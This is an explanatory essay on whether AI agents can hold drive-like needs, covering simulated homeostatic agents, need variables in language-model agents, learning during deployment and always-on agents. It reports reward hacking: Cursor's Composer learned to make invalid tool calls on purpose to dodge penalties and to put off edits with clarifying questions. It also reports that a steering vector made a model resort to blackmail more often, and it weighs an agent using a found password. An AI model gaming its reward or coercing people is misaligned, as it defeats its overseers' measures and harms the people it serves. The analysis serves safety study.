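Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages of controllers in parallel for 100 controller lifetimes in each condition, and repeated each condition with three random seeds. He measured occupancy, the share of time spent in the food region, over the last twenty lifetimes. A separate, weak automatic force pushed the body towards an estimate of where the food was.

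In the first of three simulated worlds, this estimate was good enough to bring the body close to the food. Selection favoured a nearly constant backward push over the sensor-based steering that Shkolnikov had expected. The push kept the body too slow for its heading to update and left it resting just inside the food region. A constant push that used no sensors produced the same gain. A steering controller that Shkolnikov wrote by hand did better, so the population had settled on a solution that was easier to find.

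He then made the estimate out of date, so that a constant push no longer worked well. In this second world, occupancy rose from 0.034 in the starting population to between 0.684 and 0.856, and the controllers came to rely on the food sensor. In the third world, he changed the rules halfway through a run and compared populations that kept mutating with frozen copies.

| World | Adapting populations, three seeds | Comparison |
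|---|---|---|
| 2: estimate out of date | 0.684, 0.740, 0.856 | 0.405 for the best constant push; 0.674 for the hand-written controller |
| 3: food sensor's left and right swapped | Above 0.405 in all three | Below 0.01 for frozen populations |
| 3: food moved to another source | 0.802, 0.540, 0.715 | 0.433, 0.173, 0.198 for frozen populations |

Recovery in the third world depended on how mutation worked. Populations whose mutation size could evolve recovered every time. Of two versions with a fixed mutation size, one stayed near zero in all three runs and the other reached 0.442, 0.531 and 0.048. Shkolnikov counts each seed as one observation, so each condition has three, and he claims to show a mechanism rather than to estimate its size reliably.

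The clock has almost none of the features of a drive. It runs down, but food only slows it and nothing restores it, so the need is never satisfied.

Shkolnikov's larger proposal would connect such a state to behaviour. A trained component, the "artificial id", would hold the priority of each of the agent's current pursuits, and a language model would turn those priorities into plans. He has not built this. His experiment used no language model and did not test the proposal's main feature, persistence from one task to the next. Of the nine risks he lists for persistent agents, he marks two as demonstrated, one as implied and six as not tested.

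### A proposed need vector for conversation

In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, Mikeda and Goertzel (2026) propose an agent with explicit needs that can influence its behaviour. The agent mainly talks, so its needs are social and intellectual. They include competence, reducing uncertainty, affiliation with the user, caring for the user, and legitimacy, which means staying within proper limits. A need vector lists one number for each need. The agent should keep each number within an acceptable band, because an agent that maximised caring, for example, would give people constant attention.

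The strength of the urge behind need i is

uᵢ = ωᵢ × φᵢ(tᵢ − nᵢ)

where tᵢ is the target, nᵢ the current level, ωᵢ the importance of the need, and φᵢ a curve that makes large gaps count for disproportionately more than small ones. Mikeda and Goertzel suggest an S-shaped curve. With one such curve, φ(gap) = 1/(1 + e^(−10 × (gap − 0.5))), a gap of 0.2 gives an urge of about 0.05 and a gap of 0.8 gives about 0.95. A gap four times as wide produces an urge about twenty times as strong.

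The paper also describes nᵢ as the deficit itself, which is a flaw in the notation because the urge would then weaken as the deficit grew. The formula works only if nᵢ is a level, like h in the homeostatic formulas. The paper gives no rule for how a level falls with time. Instead, the agent re-estimates its needs at each turn from the conversation and its memory, then blends the result with its previous state. If a user stayed away for a week, the affiliation urge would be stronger on their return only if the estimate took the absence into account.

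In the design, urges affect almost everything the agent does. They first set six aspects of its style of thinking, such as how fast it works and how confident it must be before making a claim. The agent then interprets the situation, lists possible actions (including staying silent), scores them, acts, and compares the result with the change it expected in its needs.

For each goal, an action's score is the geometric mean of the ratings in its favour, multiplied by (1 − objection) for each objection. Suppose the shop agent, still locked out of the payment site, finds an old password in an email. Using it might rate 0.9 for both speed and likely success, with an objection of 0.95 for legitimacy. The score is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045, so the objection works almost as a veto. Asking the owner might rate 0.5 for both speed and likely success, with no objection, and so scores 0.5.

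But this scoring belongs to a slow, deliberate process, and the design blends it with a fast one that acts on the most pressing need. The share of the fast process is

λ = σ(α × urgency + β × arousal − γ × need for careful thought)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With α, β and γ all equal to 1, an urgency of 2, an arousal of 1 and a need for careful thought of 1 give the fast process 88 per cent of the weight. Legitimacy risks are supposed to raise the need for careful thought, and raising it to 4 cuts the share to 27 per cent. So whether a growing urge could override the objection to the old password depends on constants that the paper leaves open.

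Mikeda and Goertzel report no experiments on the design. They call it "an architectural synthesis with partial formalization" and say it is not a complete implemented system. They work through on paper two example agents, a meditation companion and a research assistant.

### The earlier systems they criticise

Mikeda and Goertzel argue that earlier language-model agents lack an explicit, persistent motivational state. Their examples are *Generative Agents*, Desire-Driven Autonomy, and Inner Thoughts, a system for deciding when to join a conversation. They criticize Inner Thoughts for reducing motivation to a single number.

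The criticism fits the first of these well. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) simulated a town of 25 characters, all run by a version of ChatGPT. Software saves each character's observations in a "memory stream" and retrieves entries that are recent, important or relevant to the current situation. In the best-known demonstration, the researchers gave one character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, characters passed on invitations, and five of them turned up at the right time. Isabella's wish for a party is a saved record of a goal the researchers supplied, and no variable makes it stronger as the day approaches.

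One quantity in the system does build up. The model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10, and when the ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the software prompts the model to draw general conclusions from them. This happens two or three times a simulated day. The total triggers an action when it passes a threshold, much as the temperature does in a thermostat, but it affects only the timing of these reflections.

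*Humanoid Agents* (Wang, Chiu and Chiu, 2023) added needs to this system. Each character has scores from 0 to 10 for fullness, fun, health, social contact and energy, which fall at random. Over five hours, fullness and health lose about 1 point, fun and social contact about 4, and energy about 5. When a score reaches 3 or lower, the software describes it in words, such as "slightly hungry" at 3 or "extremely hungry" at 0, and prompts the model to decide whether to change the character's plan. An activity that meets the need adds a point.

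Wang and colleagues tested the needs by starting eight characters with one need's score at zero. They compared the time each character spent meeting that need over a day with the time it spent in an ordinary run.

| Need set to zero | Average change in time spent meeting it |
|---|---|
| Health | +156% |
| Energy | +56% |
| Fullness | +35% |
| Social contact | +12% |
| Fun | −9% |

This is the most direct evidence that a need variable can change what a language-model agent does, but the results are uneven. One hungry character spent 112 per cent more time eating, while another spent 45 per cent less. Wang and colleagues give a probable explanation for the weak results for fun and social contact. In normal runs the characters already spent 11 of their 18 waking hours on things they enjoyed, so the shortage disappeared early in the day.

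The test is also relevant to resets. The software prompts the model separately for each decision, every fifteen simulated minutes, and the model keeps nothing between calls. The score persists across calls, so it can keep falling through the afternoon.

*Simulating Human-like Daily Activities with Desire-driven Autonomy* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar agent, D2A, which proposes and chooses its own activities according to its desires. D2A stores each desire as a number from 0 to 10, which drops by 1 with a set probability at every step and changes again after each action. Mikeda and Goertzel object that these desires exist only as text in a prompt and do not rest on persistent deficits, but the stored numbers do persist between steps. The numbers reach the model as text, as would the needs of most agents built around a language model. A fairer criticism is that the runs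 were short, at 8, 12 or 42 steps.

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) groups Humanoid Agents and D2A with newer agents that choose actions based on their values or on how much they weigh other people's interests.

### An agent trained on its own needs

In all these characters, the model responds to hunger because its training text describes how hungry people behave. An agent can also learn from the need itself. Yoshida and colleagues present this approach, homeostatic reinforcement learning, as a possible basis for future AI and robots. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it over a long run with simulated animals.

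The animal has four legs, eight joints and two nutrient levels, red and blue, both with a set point of 0. Each level drops by 0.00015 at every step, which represents a twentieth of a second, and eating a ball of food of the matching colour raises it by 0.1. One ball therefore offsets about 33 seconds of depletion. The animal dies if either level goes above 1 or below −1, so it can die from overeating as well as from starvation. A full training episode lasts 60,000 steps, or 50 simulated minutes, and the animal must eat at least 80 balls of each colour to survive it.

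A neural network controls the joints. Its inputs are the body's posture, the direction and distance of the food, and the two nutrient levels. The reward is the reduction in the nutrient levels' squared distance from their set point, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture. The reward has no separate term for walking or finding food, but the animals learned to do both over about 150 million training steps.

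After training, the researchers fixed the weights and tested what the animals ate. Animals with this basic metabolism picked the colour they were short of. In a second version, the body could turn a surplus of one nutrient into the other, and these animals ate only when they were short of both. The reward rule was the same in both versions, so the difference in behaviour came from how the needs rose and fell.

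Yoshida and colleagues also changed the animals' long-term behaviour by giving the blue shortage up to 16 times the weight of the red one. As that weight grew, the animals let their red level stray further from its set point, and their diet came closer to that of an animal that ignores red.

In another test, balls of every colour contained the same mixture of nutrients. When the mixture contained little blue, the animals kept eating although they already had too much red. The researchers suggest that the animals were still trying to collect blue balls, because in training those had always relieved a blue shortage. The animals' needs reflected their current nutrient levels, but what they had learned about meeting those needs was out of date. The averages exclude animals that died before the end of this test, which may make the behaviour look better regulated than it was.

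Of all these systems, the simulated animal shows the four marks of a drive most clearly. Its shortage grows with every step, lasts until it eats the right food, determines where it walks and what it eats, and disappears at the set point. It kept this up for thousands of steps, whereas the language models in *BioBlue* often lost control of a single level within a hundred steps. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since those models hadn't been trained to keep a level steady, which was the animal's only task.

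### Does the drive belong to the model or the harness?

| System | Builds up | Outlasts its trigger | Affects many choices | Subsides when satisfied | Where the state is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood vector with inertia | Yes | Yes, for several turns | Tone only, as far as tested | No need to satisfy | Harness |
| Artificial Id | The clock runs down | The body lasts, but each clock ends with its controller | No | No | Simulation |
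| Mikeda and Goertzel's design | Not specified | Intended | Intended | Intended | Harness |
| Generative Agents | Only the importance total | Until the character reflects | No | Yes | Harness |
| Humanoid Agents | Yes | Yes | Some, through changes of plan | Yes, as judged by the model | Harness |
| D2A | Yes | Yes, within a run | Choice of activity | Yes | Harness |
| Simulated animal | Yes | Yes | Yes, within foraging | Yes | Simulated body |

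All of the language-model systems store the need state outside the model. In Humanoid Agents, for example, an operator can end a character's hunger at once by changing its fullness from 0 to 10, without changing the model. If the operator instead replaced the model and kept fullness at 0, the character would still be hungry.

But the harness only supplies a score for each need, which affects behavior through the model's response to it. The harness treated all five needs in much the same way, yet the characters reacted strongly to poor health and hardly at all to loneliness. Some of that difference came from how the characters' days were already filled, and some may well have come from what the model had learned about sick and lonely people. A model with different weights might respond differently to the same score.

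Whether a hunger stored in the harness is the agent's own depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the model and harness together, the drive belongs to it. Storing the hunger outside the model doesn't by itself rule this out, since much of a mouse's hunger is also outside the neurons that choose its next action, in its fat stores and blood. If the agent is the model alone, the model is only responding to a report of someone else's need. This is literally true in Humanoid Agents, where the model writes the part of a character.

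More importantly, the need reaches a language model as words, just as a saved note does. A model could treat "extremely hungry" as an instruction, as a fact about a character, or as a detail to ignore. The simulated animal can't interpret its need in these different ways, because training shaped its whole network around the two levels. None of these experiments tested whether a need variable still affects a language model's choices after the model is told to disregard it. Such a test would show how strongly the variable influences the model.

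A designer also has to choose what lowers the number. In Humanoid Agents, the model rates whether an activity has met a need. It credited 34 per cent of one day's activities with improving the character's health, while human raters credited 4.9 per cent. It wrongly counted a pharmacist's work with other people's medicines as good for his own health. A shop agent that rated its own progress this way might lower its "checkout broken" number after writing a thorough report about the fault. If the harness lowered the number only after a customer had completed a payment, the number would stay high until the page worked.

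## What would learning during deployment add?

The need variables in language-model agents are all stored outside the model, whose weights stay fixed. If the shop's checkout stays broken for a month, the harness may show the agent a larger number on the thirtieth day than on the first, but the same weights determine how the agent responds to it. An animal's brain keeps changing while the animal goes hungry. If an agent's weights also changed as it worked, its past could affect its behavior without appearing in its context.

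### Learning in context, in text and in weights

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, treats each step of learning as an update rule U:

U(θ, s, e) = (θ′, s′)

θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the harness saves, and e for the new experience. The rule turns the old weights and saved state into new ones, θ′ and s′. When the model is frozen, θ′ equals θ and only s changes. The shop agent's notes and a character's hunger score are both examples of this.

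Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), divide continual learning into three levels, according to what changes.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| CL1, in context | The text the model has in front of it | Until the session ends |
| CL2, storage-based | Files or a database outside the model | Across sessions |
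| CL3, parameter-based | The system's own parameters, such as the weights | Across sessions |

Their use of the term is broad, since learning at CL1 disappears with the session. One system can combine all three levels.

At CL3, past experience can affect the model without being loaded as text. A saved note has an effect only if the software loads it, whereas a changed weight takes part in processing every input. A weight change can also affect behaviour in contexts very different from the one that caused it. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. They also cite experiments in which training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour made models misbehave in other contexts. A note about the payment site, fetched only for payment tasks, is much less likely to affect behaviour elsewhere.

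### Systems that change their weights in use

The clearest commercial examples come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trained Tab on users' acceptances and rejections. The model was handling over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them 28 per cent more often.

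In March 2026, Cursor reported using a similar method on Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version, and releases it if the results are good (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Cursor can do this as often as every five hours.

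It isn't obvious that this counts as CL3. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions released by a provider because they are interested in systems that adapt continuously and autonomously. Cursor's models change several times a day in response to experience, but the company runs the updates and decides whether to release the result. All users also get the same weights. Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests during one update cycle, so one programmer's frustration hardly affects them. Weights shared this widely are poorly suited to holding one agent's drive-like state. If the shop agent ran on them, ten days with a broken checkout in one shop would barely change them, and any change would reach every other shop.

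Google researchers are working on a more autonomous method. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. The proposed model alternates between a wake phase, in which it takes in new information, and a sleep phase, in which it takes in little or none. During sleep, it activates unused parameters and trains them to reproduce what its faster-changing parts have learned. It then generates practice data and trains on it, which the researchers call dreaming. This process changes the model's weights, whereas Anthropic's feature of the same name only rewrites files.

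Google Research publicised the method on 27 October 2026. That November, Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* still discussed what would follow "if this design ships". It also noted that people define the training rules, contrary to the popular claim that the model improves itself without supervision.

No general-purpose model on public release has been confirmed to update its own weights through everyday use. Wilf-Townsend (2025) wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that no AI lab had released one, and ten months later Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed language models as "largely static". These statements don't rule out a release since then, or a system that a company uses only internally.

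### A habit and a need over 100 sessions

Cursor's updates show how reward changes a model's dispositions. Jain gives a simplified version of Tab's reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

So showing a suggestion raises the expected reward only when the user has more than a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. Tab's real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions.

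Under the simplified rule, the eleventh suggestion a user accepts in an afternoon earns 0.75, the same as the first. For an animal, each mouthful of food reduces the value of the next. The rule strengthens a habit, meaning a tendency that grows when reward follows the behaviour and persists afterwards.

Suppose that the shop agent's weights update after every session. At first it checks the order database before replying to a customer 20 per cent of the time. Checking leads to better replies, so each update closes 2 per cent of the remaining distance to 100 per cent. After n updates, the chance of checking is

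1 − 0.8 × 0.98ⁿ

In the same sessions, the agent makes 20 edits to the shop's website and then backs it up. Before the backup, a crash could wipe out any of these edits. The number of unsaved edits is a need because it grows until the agent makes a backup and then drops to zero.

| Session | Chance of checking the database | Unsaved edits at the start | Just before the backup | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
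| 1 | 20% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 33% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 70% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 89% | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The habit builds up over 100 sessions but stays the same within each one. The need goes through its whole cycle in every session and is no stronger in the hundredth than in the first. If the agent skips a backup, the need climbs to 40. The habit doesn't grow when the agent goes a week without customers, and checking the database for one customer doesn't change how likely the agent is to check for the next.

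The two differ even more after repeated failure, because an ordinary reward update weakens a behaviour that failed, while an unmet need would strengthen it. If the payment site rejects the agent's login and the reward rule penalises the rejection, each update makes the agent less likely to try again. That may be sensible, but hungry rats keep working as food gets harder to obtain.

Cursor's Composer shows what can happen when nothing satisfies a learned tendency. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues explain that, because of a quirk in the reward, "the incentive never reverses", and that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if left alone. An animal's incentive to eat, by contrast, reverses once the animal is past its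 set point. Cursor's engineers noticed the fall in editing through monitoring and changed the reward to supply the missing limit.

### What would make a weight change drive-like

A developer could make the reward depend on need. Under Keramati and Gutkin's rule, reward equals the reduction in drive. If the drive is the square of the number of unsaved edits, backing up 20 edits earns 400 and backing up 2 earns 4. The updates would be larger when the need was greater, but they would still leave a habit of making backups. Yoshida's simulated animals learned from this kind of reward, but their hunger depended on their nutrient levels, not on their network weights.

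For the weights to hold the hunger itself, they would have to follow the need in both directions. Imagine one extra weight, b, that shifts the model's activations towards the "desperate" vector that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each day that the checkout is broken, the software applies the rule

next b = 0.9 × b + 0.01

and it sets b to zero when a customer completes a payment. After a week without a sale, b is about 0.05. In the steering experiments, adding the vector at that strength was enough to make an early version of the model resort to blackmail far more often. Steering one model by hand is only a rough guide to what a stored weight would do in another. Still, this arrangement would build up, outlast the day's events, affect unrelated choices and subside when the need was met.

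The state b would follow the same arithmetic as a need variable given to the model as a sentence, but it would reach the model as a change in its activations, so the model could not dismiss it as an out-of-date report. Neither Cursor nor Google describes an update like this. Cursor's updates follow users' reactions, and Google's sleep phase runs periodically to store knowledge.

Some research designs do have weights that change quickly enough to hold a temporary state. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz and colleagues give each block of a model its own update frequency, the number of times it updates while the slowest block updates once. If the slowest block updates every 1,000 steps, a block with a frequency of 10 updates every 100. Blocks that update more often replace old information sooner. In a different paper with the same title, Lee, McLeish and colleagues periodically convert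 a model's recent context into "fast weights" and then clear the stored keys and values.

Both designs are for storing information, and neither paper presents its design as a source of motivation. In a long session, an operator can remove the effect of failed tests by deleting the error messages, but this would not work if the model had already converted those messages into fast weights. In that respect the model would be more like the mouse, which has no transcript to edit.

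### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Changing weights repeatedly is difficult, which is partly why so few deployed systems do it. The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) describe in *Introducing Nested Learning* as the loss of proficiency on old tasks when a model learns new ones. The same weights serve many skills, so an update that improves the shop agent's replies to customers might damage its ability to repair web pages. In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) add that training can become unstable and that networks can lose plasticity, meaning they become less able to learn anything new.

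These obstacles matter more for a drive than for a habit. A habit can form through small changes in one direction, but a hunger stored in the weights would have to be raised and lowered in every cycle. A hundred sessions of backups would therefore require at least two hundred updates, each of which might disturb other skills. Loss of plasticity would be a particular problem if it set in while the need was high, because the agent might then stay "hungry" after the need had been met.

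The proposed remedies mostly make updates rarer or keep new knowledge separate from old. Dorovatas and colleagues would store new experience in a long-term memory outside the core model and only occasionally transfer it into the weights. Google's method stores new knowledge in separate parameters so that it doesn't overwrite the old. Search Engine Journal reports that when a model learned to translate a series of unfamiliar languages, it got hardly any worse at the earlier ones, while models using standard fine-tuning forgot them.

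Rare updates work well for knowledge, but they could only track a need that lasts for days, such as the broken checkout. If a backup became urgent at ten o'clock and ran at half past, the need would be gone before the next version arrived, even at Composer's fastest pace.

### Bounded and readable updates

An operator who finds "third time blocked" in the shop agent's notes can change it to "first time". There is no single line to edit when a habit or drive is spread over billions of weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, one of a series of posts about agents that learn after release, makes two distinctions between kinds of updates. Updates are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, and inscrutable if they can't. They are bounded if there is a limit to how far the agent can move from the version its developer tested, and unbounded if there isn't.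 Both distinctions are matters of degree. Text is usually easier to read than weights, although researchers may be able to interpret some weight updates.

The accumulator in the earlier worked example had an upper bound of 10 because it lost a tenth of its level at each session. Without that loss, it would reach 100 after 100 sessions and keep climbing. The loss also shrinks differences between copies of the agent. Two copies that start 5 units apart and then have identical experiences will be about 1.7 units apart after ten sessions. Update rules with this property are called contractive, and Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest them as one way to make a learning system's behaviour easier to predict.

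They also suggest "circuit-breakers" that pause learning or roll it back. A rollback can remove a motive stored in the weights, much as wiping the memory store can remove one stored in notes. An experimenter could give the shop agent's current weights and last month's weights the same notes and tasks. If only the current version neglects refunds to chase the payment login, something it learned in between caused the change. Like wiping the store, a rollback also removes useful things, in this case every skill learned since the earlier version.

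Bounding a motive makes it easier to contain but doesn't make it readable. In the example, the weight b could never exceed 0.1, but nobody could tell from the notes or logs why the agent had become more reckless.

### Deployment as another round of training

Before release, a developer can choose what a model trains on and remove tasks that reward bad behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that an agent that learns at work would, in effect, enter a new phase of training whose objective is to do well at whatever job it has. Nobody would have chosen those tasks with safety in mind. The post compares this with how jobs can change people. Someone whose employer rewards billable hours may become less honest about their hours, and a salesperson may become more manipulative. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated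 student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

Cursor's experience partly supports the argument. The company chose the reward, but it did not foresee everything the reward would encourage. At first, it discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a faulty request to other software. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

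Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are also a safeguard. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people who need working code notice when they don't get it, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. This is a reasonable point about faults that users or engineers can see, but users offer less protection against a tendency that pleases them or doesn't show up in any measure the company watches. The post on safety suggests continuing to train the agent's character during deployment, so that good conduct doesn't depend only on users' reactions.

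Learning after release also brings back the training episode. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so its updates can reward only results that appear within that time. Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks and is adapting its training to less frequent feedback. If the shop agent received one score for a week's sales, updates could reward it for writing more insistent notes about unfinished work, as long as it sold more in sessions where it read such notes. The weights would then store only the habit of writing these notes, but the notes could become more urgent each day the checkout stayed broken.

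## What does running without a break add?

A mouse gets hungrier overnight without doing anything, but a language model computes nothing while nobody is running it. If an operator stops the shop agent, freezes its inbox and clock, and restarts everything a month later, the agent will carry on as if no time had passed. Idle time can affect the agent only through something that changes in the meantime, such as a clock, a log or the shop itself.

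Continuous operation is also separate from memory. The servers behind a popular chatbot run its model day and night, but may keep nothing from one conversation to the next. An agent that runs for ten minutes a month can still carry information forward if it starts by reading good notes from earlier sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, reserves the term "always-on" for agents whose behaviour depends on state from earlier sessions, whether or not they run every second. That definition includes the monthly agent but not a chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations.

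### How an always-on agent works

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Building always-on agents* (November 2026), "always-on" describes only what the user experiences. The agent is asleep most of the time, meaning that no software is calling the model and it uses no tokens. When an event wakes it, a session starts, and the agent does its task, saves what happened, and goes back to sleep. Five parts surround this cycle: an inbox for events, timers, memory, permissions, and an outbox that delivers the agent's work.

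The inbox is usually a table in a database. When a customer writes or another program reports a fault, a small program adds an entry, which a worker program later passes to the agent. Anthropic recommends this for reliability. If every source called the agent directly, two simultaneous events could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. The inbox also keeps growing while the agent isn't running, unlike the agent's notes.

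The essay *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* (2026) sorts current agent products by what starts the next run and who chooses the work.

| Example | What starts the next run | Who chooses the work |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | A timetable that a person writes | A person |
| The "/goal" command in Codex and Claude Code | The agent goes straight on to another round | A person, who also defines the finish |
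| Automatic memory clean-up in Claude Code | A rule in the code: 24 hours and five sessions | The programmer |
| Codex's Persistent mode, in testing | A time that the model picks | The model, within limits |

Even in the last row, the model only picks when it will next run. Ordinary software has to track the time and call the model, so if the agent's harness has crashed, that run won't happen.

### Persistent mode in Codex

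WIRED reported on 27 August 2026 that OpenAI was developing the mode, after finding traces of it in the public code of Codex's command-line version. The setting, labeled "Continue working until put to sleep", appears in the menu where users choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning. According to Infobae's *OpenAI prepara una IA capaz de trabajar durante horas o días* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the experiment and said it had no plans for an early launch.

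*Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* describes the instructions that the model would receive, which are included in the public code. If the system runs the model again after it finishes a task, without a new user request, the model should look for useful follow-up work. Before each sleep, it records the goal, the recent status, the completion criteria, and the time of the next check. It should check active work every one to three minutes and wait longer when progress is slow.

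The essay gives a hypothetical example based on these instructions. Codex repairs a faulty test and then waits for the project's automatic checks. It wakes after two minutes, finds them still running, and goes back to sleep. When it next wakes, the checks have failed. Codex reads the logs, traces the failure to a network fault, notes this down, and postpones its next check. When everything passes, it reports to the user and asks whether to fix two similar weaknesses it has noticed. It has to ask because the instructions limit it to the scope the user has authorised and state that "persistence does not broaden that scope".

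The rule for slow progress works against anything like hunger, because it makes the agent check an unmet goal less and less often, whereas a mouse that has found no food searches harder. If the agent starts with a two-minute wait and doubles it whenever a check finds nothing new, it waits 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, so it makes five checks in the first hour or so and one in the next. This makes sense when a server is slow. The four-part record also has no entry for how long the goal has gone unmet or how many attempts have failed, although a model could put either under "recent status".

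In early September, OpenAI's servers still treated the setting as disabled. The essay offers a possible explanation from ProAgentBench, a test built from more than 28,000 real events, in which the best model correctly judged whether to step in and help only 64.4 per cent of the time. This is a guess about OpenAI's reasons, but the result does suggest that deciding when to act is harder for a model than doing the work.

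OpenAI doesn't appear to have released Persistent mode under that name since. Instead, on 29 September, it announced "agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities", according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). These agents, called Dots, run on GPT-6 Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and can handle recurring work and follow-up, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf*. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot keeps revising a sales proposal as the customer's requirements change. When its owner has given it nothing to do, a Dot does "proactive research" through connections that let it read but not send or change anything, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). By December, OpenAI had extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and to Europe, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus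 With New Automation* (2026). So consumers can now use agents that look for their own work.

### Long tasks and persistent operation

An agent can work for days without being persistent in the relevant sense. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* recommends a plan file that divides a big job into milestones, each with its own test and small enough to finish in one round. If a test fails, the agent repairs the fault before moving on. When the last milestone passes, the job is over, and any pressure that built up during it has nothing left to act on. Shkolnikov similarly argues that the length of a run matters less than whether the agent's control is organised around one run or around a system whose state continues from run to run.

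Persistent operation carries state past the end of the objective. The shop agent might finish repairing the checkout and still hold a list of things to check next week, a record of which customers it has promised to contact, and a timer. It can also create new work for itself. Suppose that each finished task leads on average to r follow-up tasks. One request then produces

1 + r + r² + r³ + …

tasks in total, which adds up to 1/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. With r at 0.5, one request leads to 2 tasks, and with r at 0.9 it leads to 10. At 1 or above, the expected total has no limit, and the agent will always have something outstanding however hard it works. The instructions for Persistent mode hold r down by confining follow-up to work closely related to the original task.

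Some requests have no end point, even if the user never follows up. "Repair the checkout" is done once the page works, but "keep the checkout working" can be satisfied today and broken again tomorrow. The second kind of goal is closer to a drive because it has a level to maintain, and a shortfall can recur after it is corrected. Persistent mode's instructions forbid the model to end a monitoring task early on its own initiative, so only the user can end it.

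Always-on agents can also keep acting on needs that have already been met. ChatGPT Pulse, an OpenAI feature that wrote each user an unprompted daily briefing, ran for nine months before the company retired it in June 2026. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* lists among Pulse's faults that it kept returning to matters users had settled weeks earlier. Research has a similar gap. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that they focus more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it or giving it up.

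### Backlogs, deadlines and budgets

A growing inbox can make an agent act more urgently each day even though the model doesn't change. Suppose the shop agent starts each day with no notes and can take 100 actions a day. Its instructions tell it to divide them between two piles of messages in proportion to their size. Ten ordinary messages arrive every day, and the agent deals with all of them, more or less thoroughly. Ten complaints about the checkout also arrive every day, but it can't close any until the owner grants access to the payment site. On day 10 the owner grants access, and the agent repairs the page and closes the complaints.

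| Day | Open complaints | Actions spent on the checkout | Actions left for each ordinary message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 67 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 2 |
| 9 | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

From outside, the agent seems to become preoccupied. By day 9 it spends nearly all its effort trying to get into the payment site and rushes its replies to everyone else. On day 11 it is relaxed and thorough again. The pattern has the four marks of a drive: it builds up, persists from day to day, takes effort from unrelated work, and subsides when the need is met. Yet every session started from the same weights and instructions, and a new copy of the agent installed on day 9 would be just as preoccupied by midday.

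The growing pile of complaints is only a rough measure of how badly the checkout page needs fixing. If customers gave up complaining and went to another shop, the pile would stop growing while the damage to the business got worse. If the owner archived the old messages, the agent would put less effort into the page even though it was still broken. The result also depends on the rule for dividing up the agent's actions. An agent that gave each message one action, on the day it arrived, would spend 10 actions on the checkout on day 9, the same as on day 1, however many complaints stayed open. Many agents have no explicit rule, and for those, the model's training determines how much a long queue affects their behavior.

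Deadlines turn idle time into pressure more directly. The pace an agent needs is the work left divided by the time left. If the shop's agent has 6 days to rewrite 12 product pages, it needs to do 2 a day. If it does nothing for the first 4 days, it needs to do 6 a day. Any session can work this out afresh from the deadline and the number of pages left. But the pressure ends when the deadline passes, even if the work isn't done, whereas an animal that misses a meal stays hungry.

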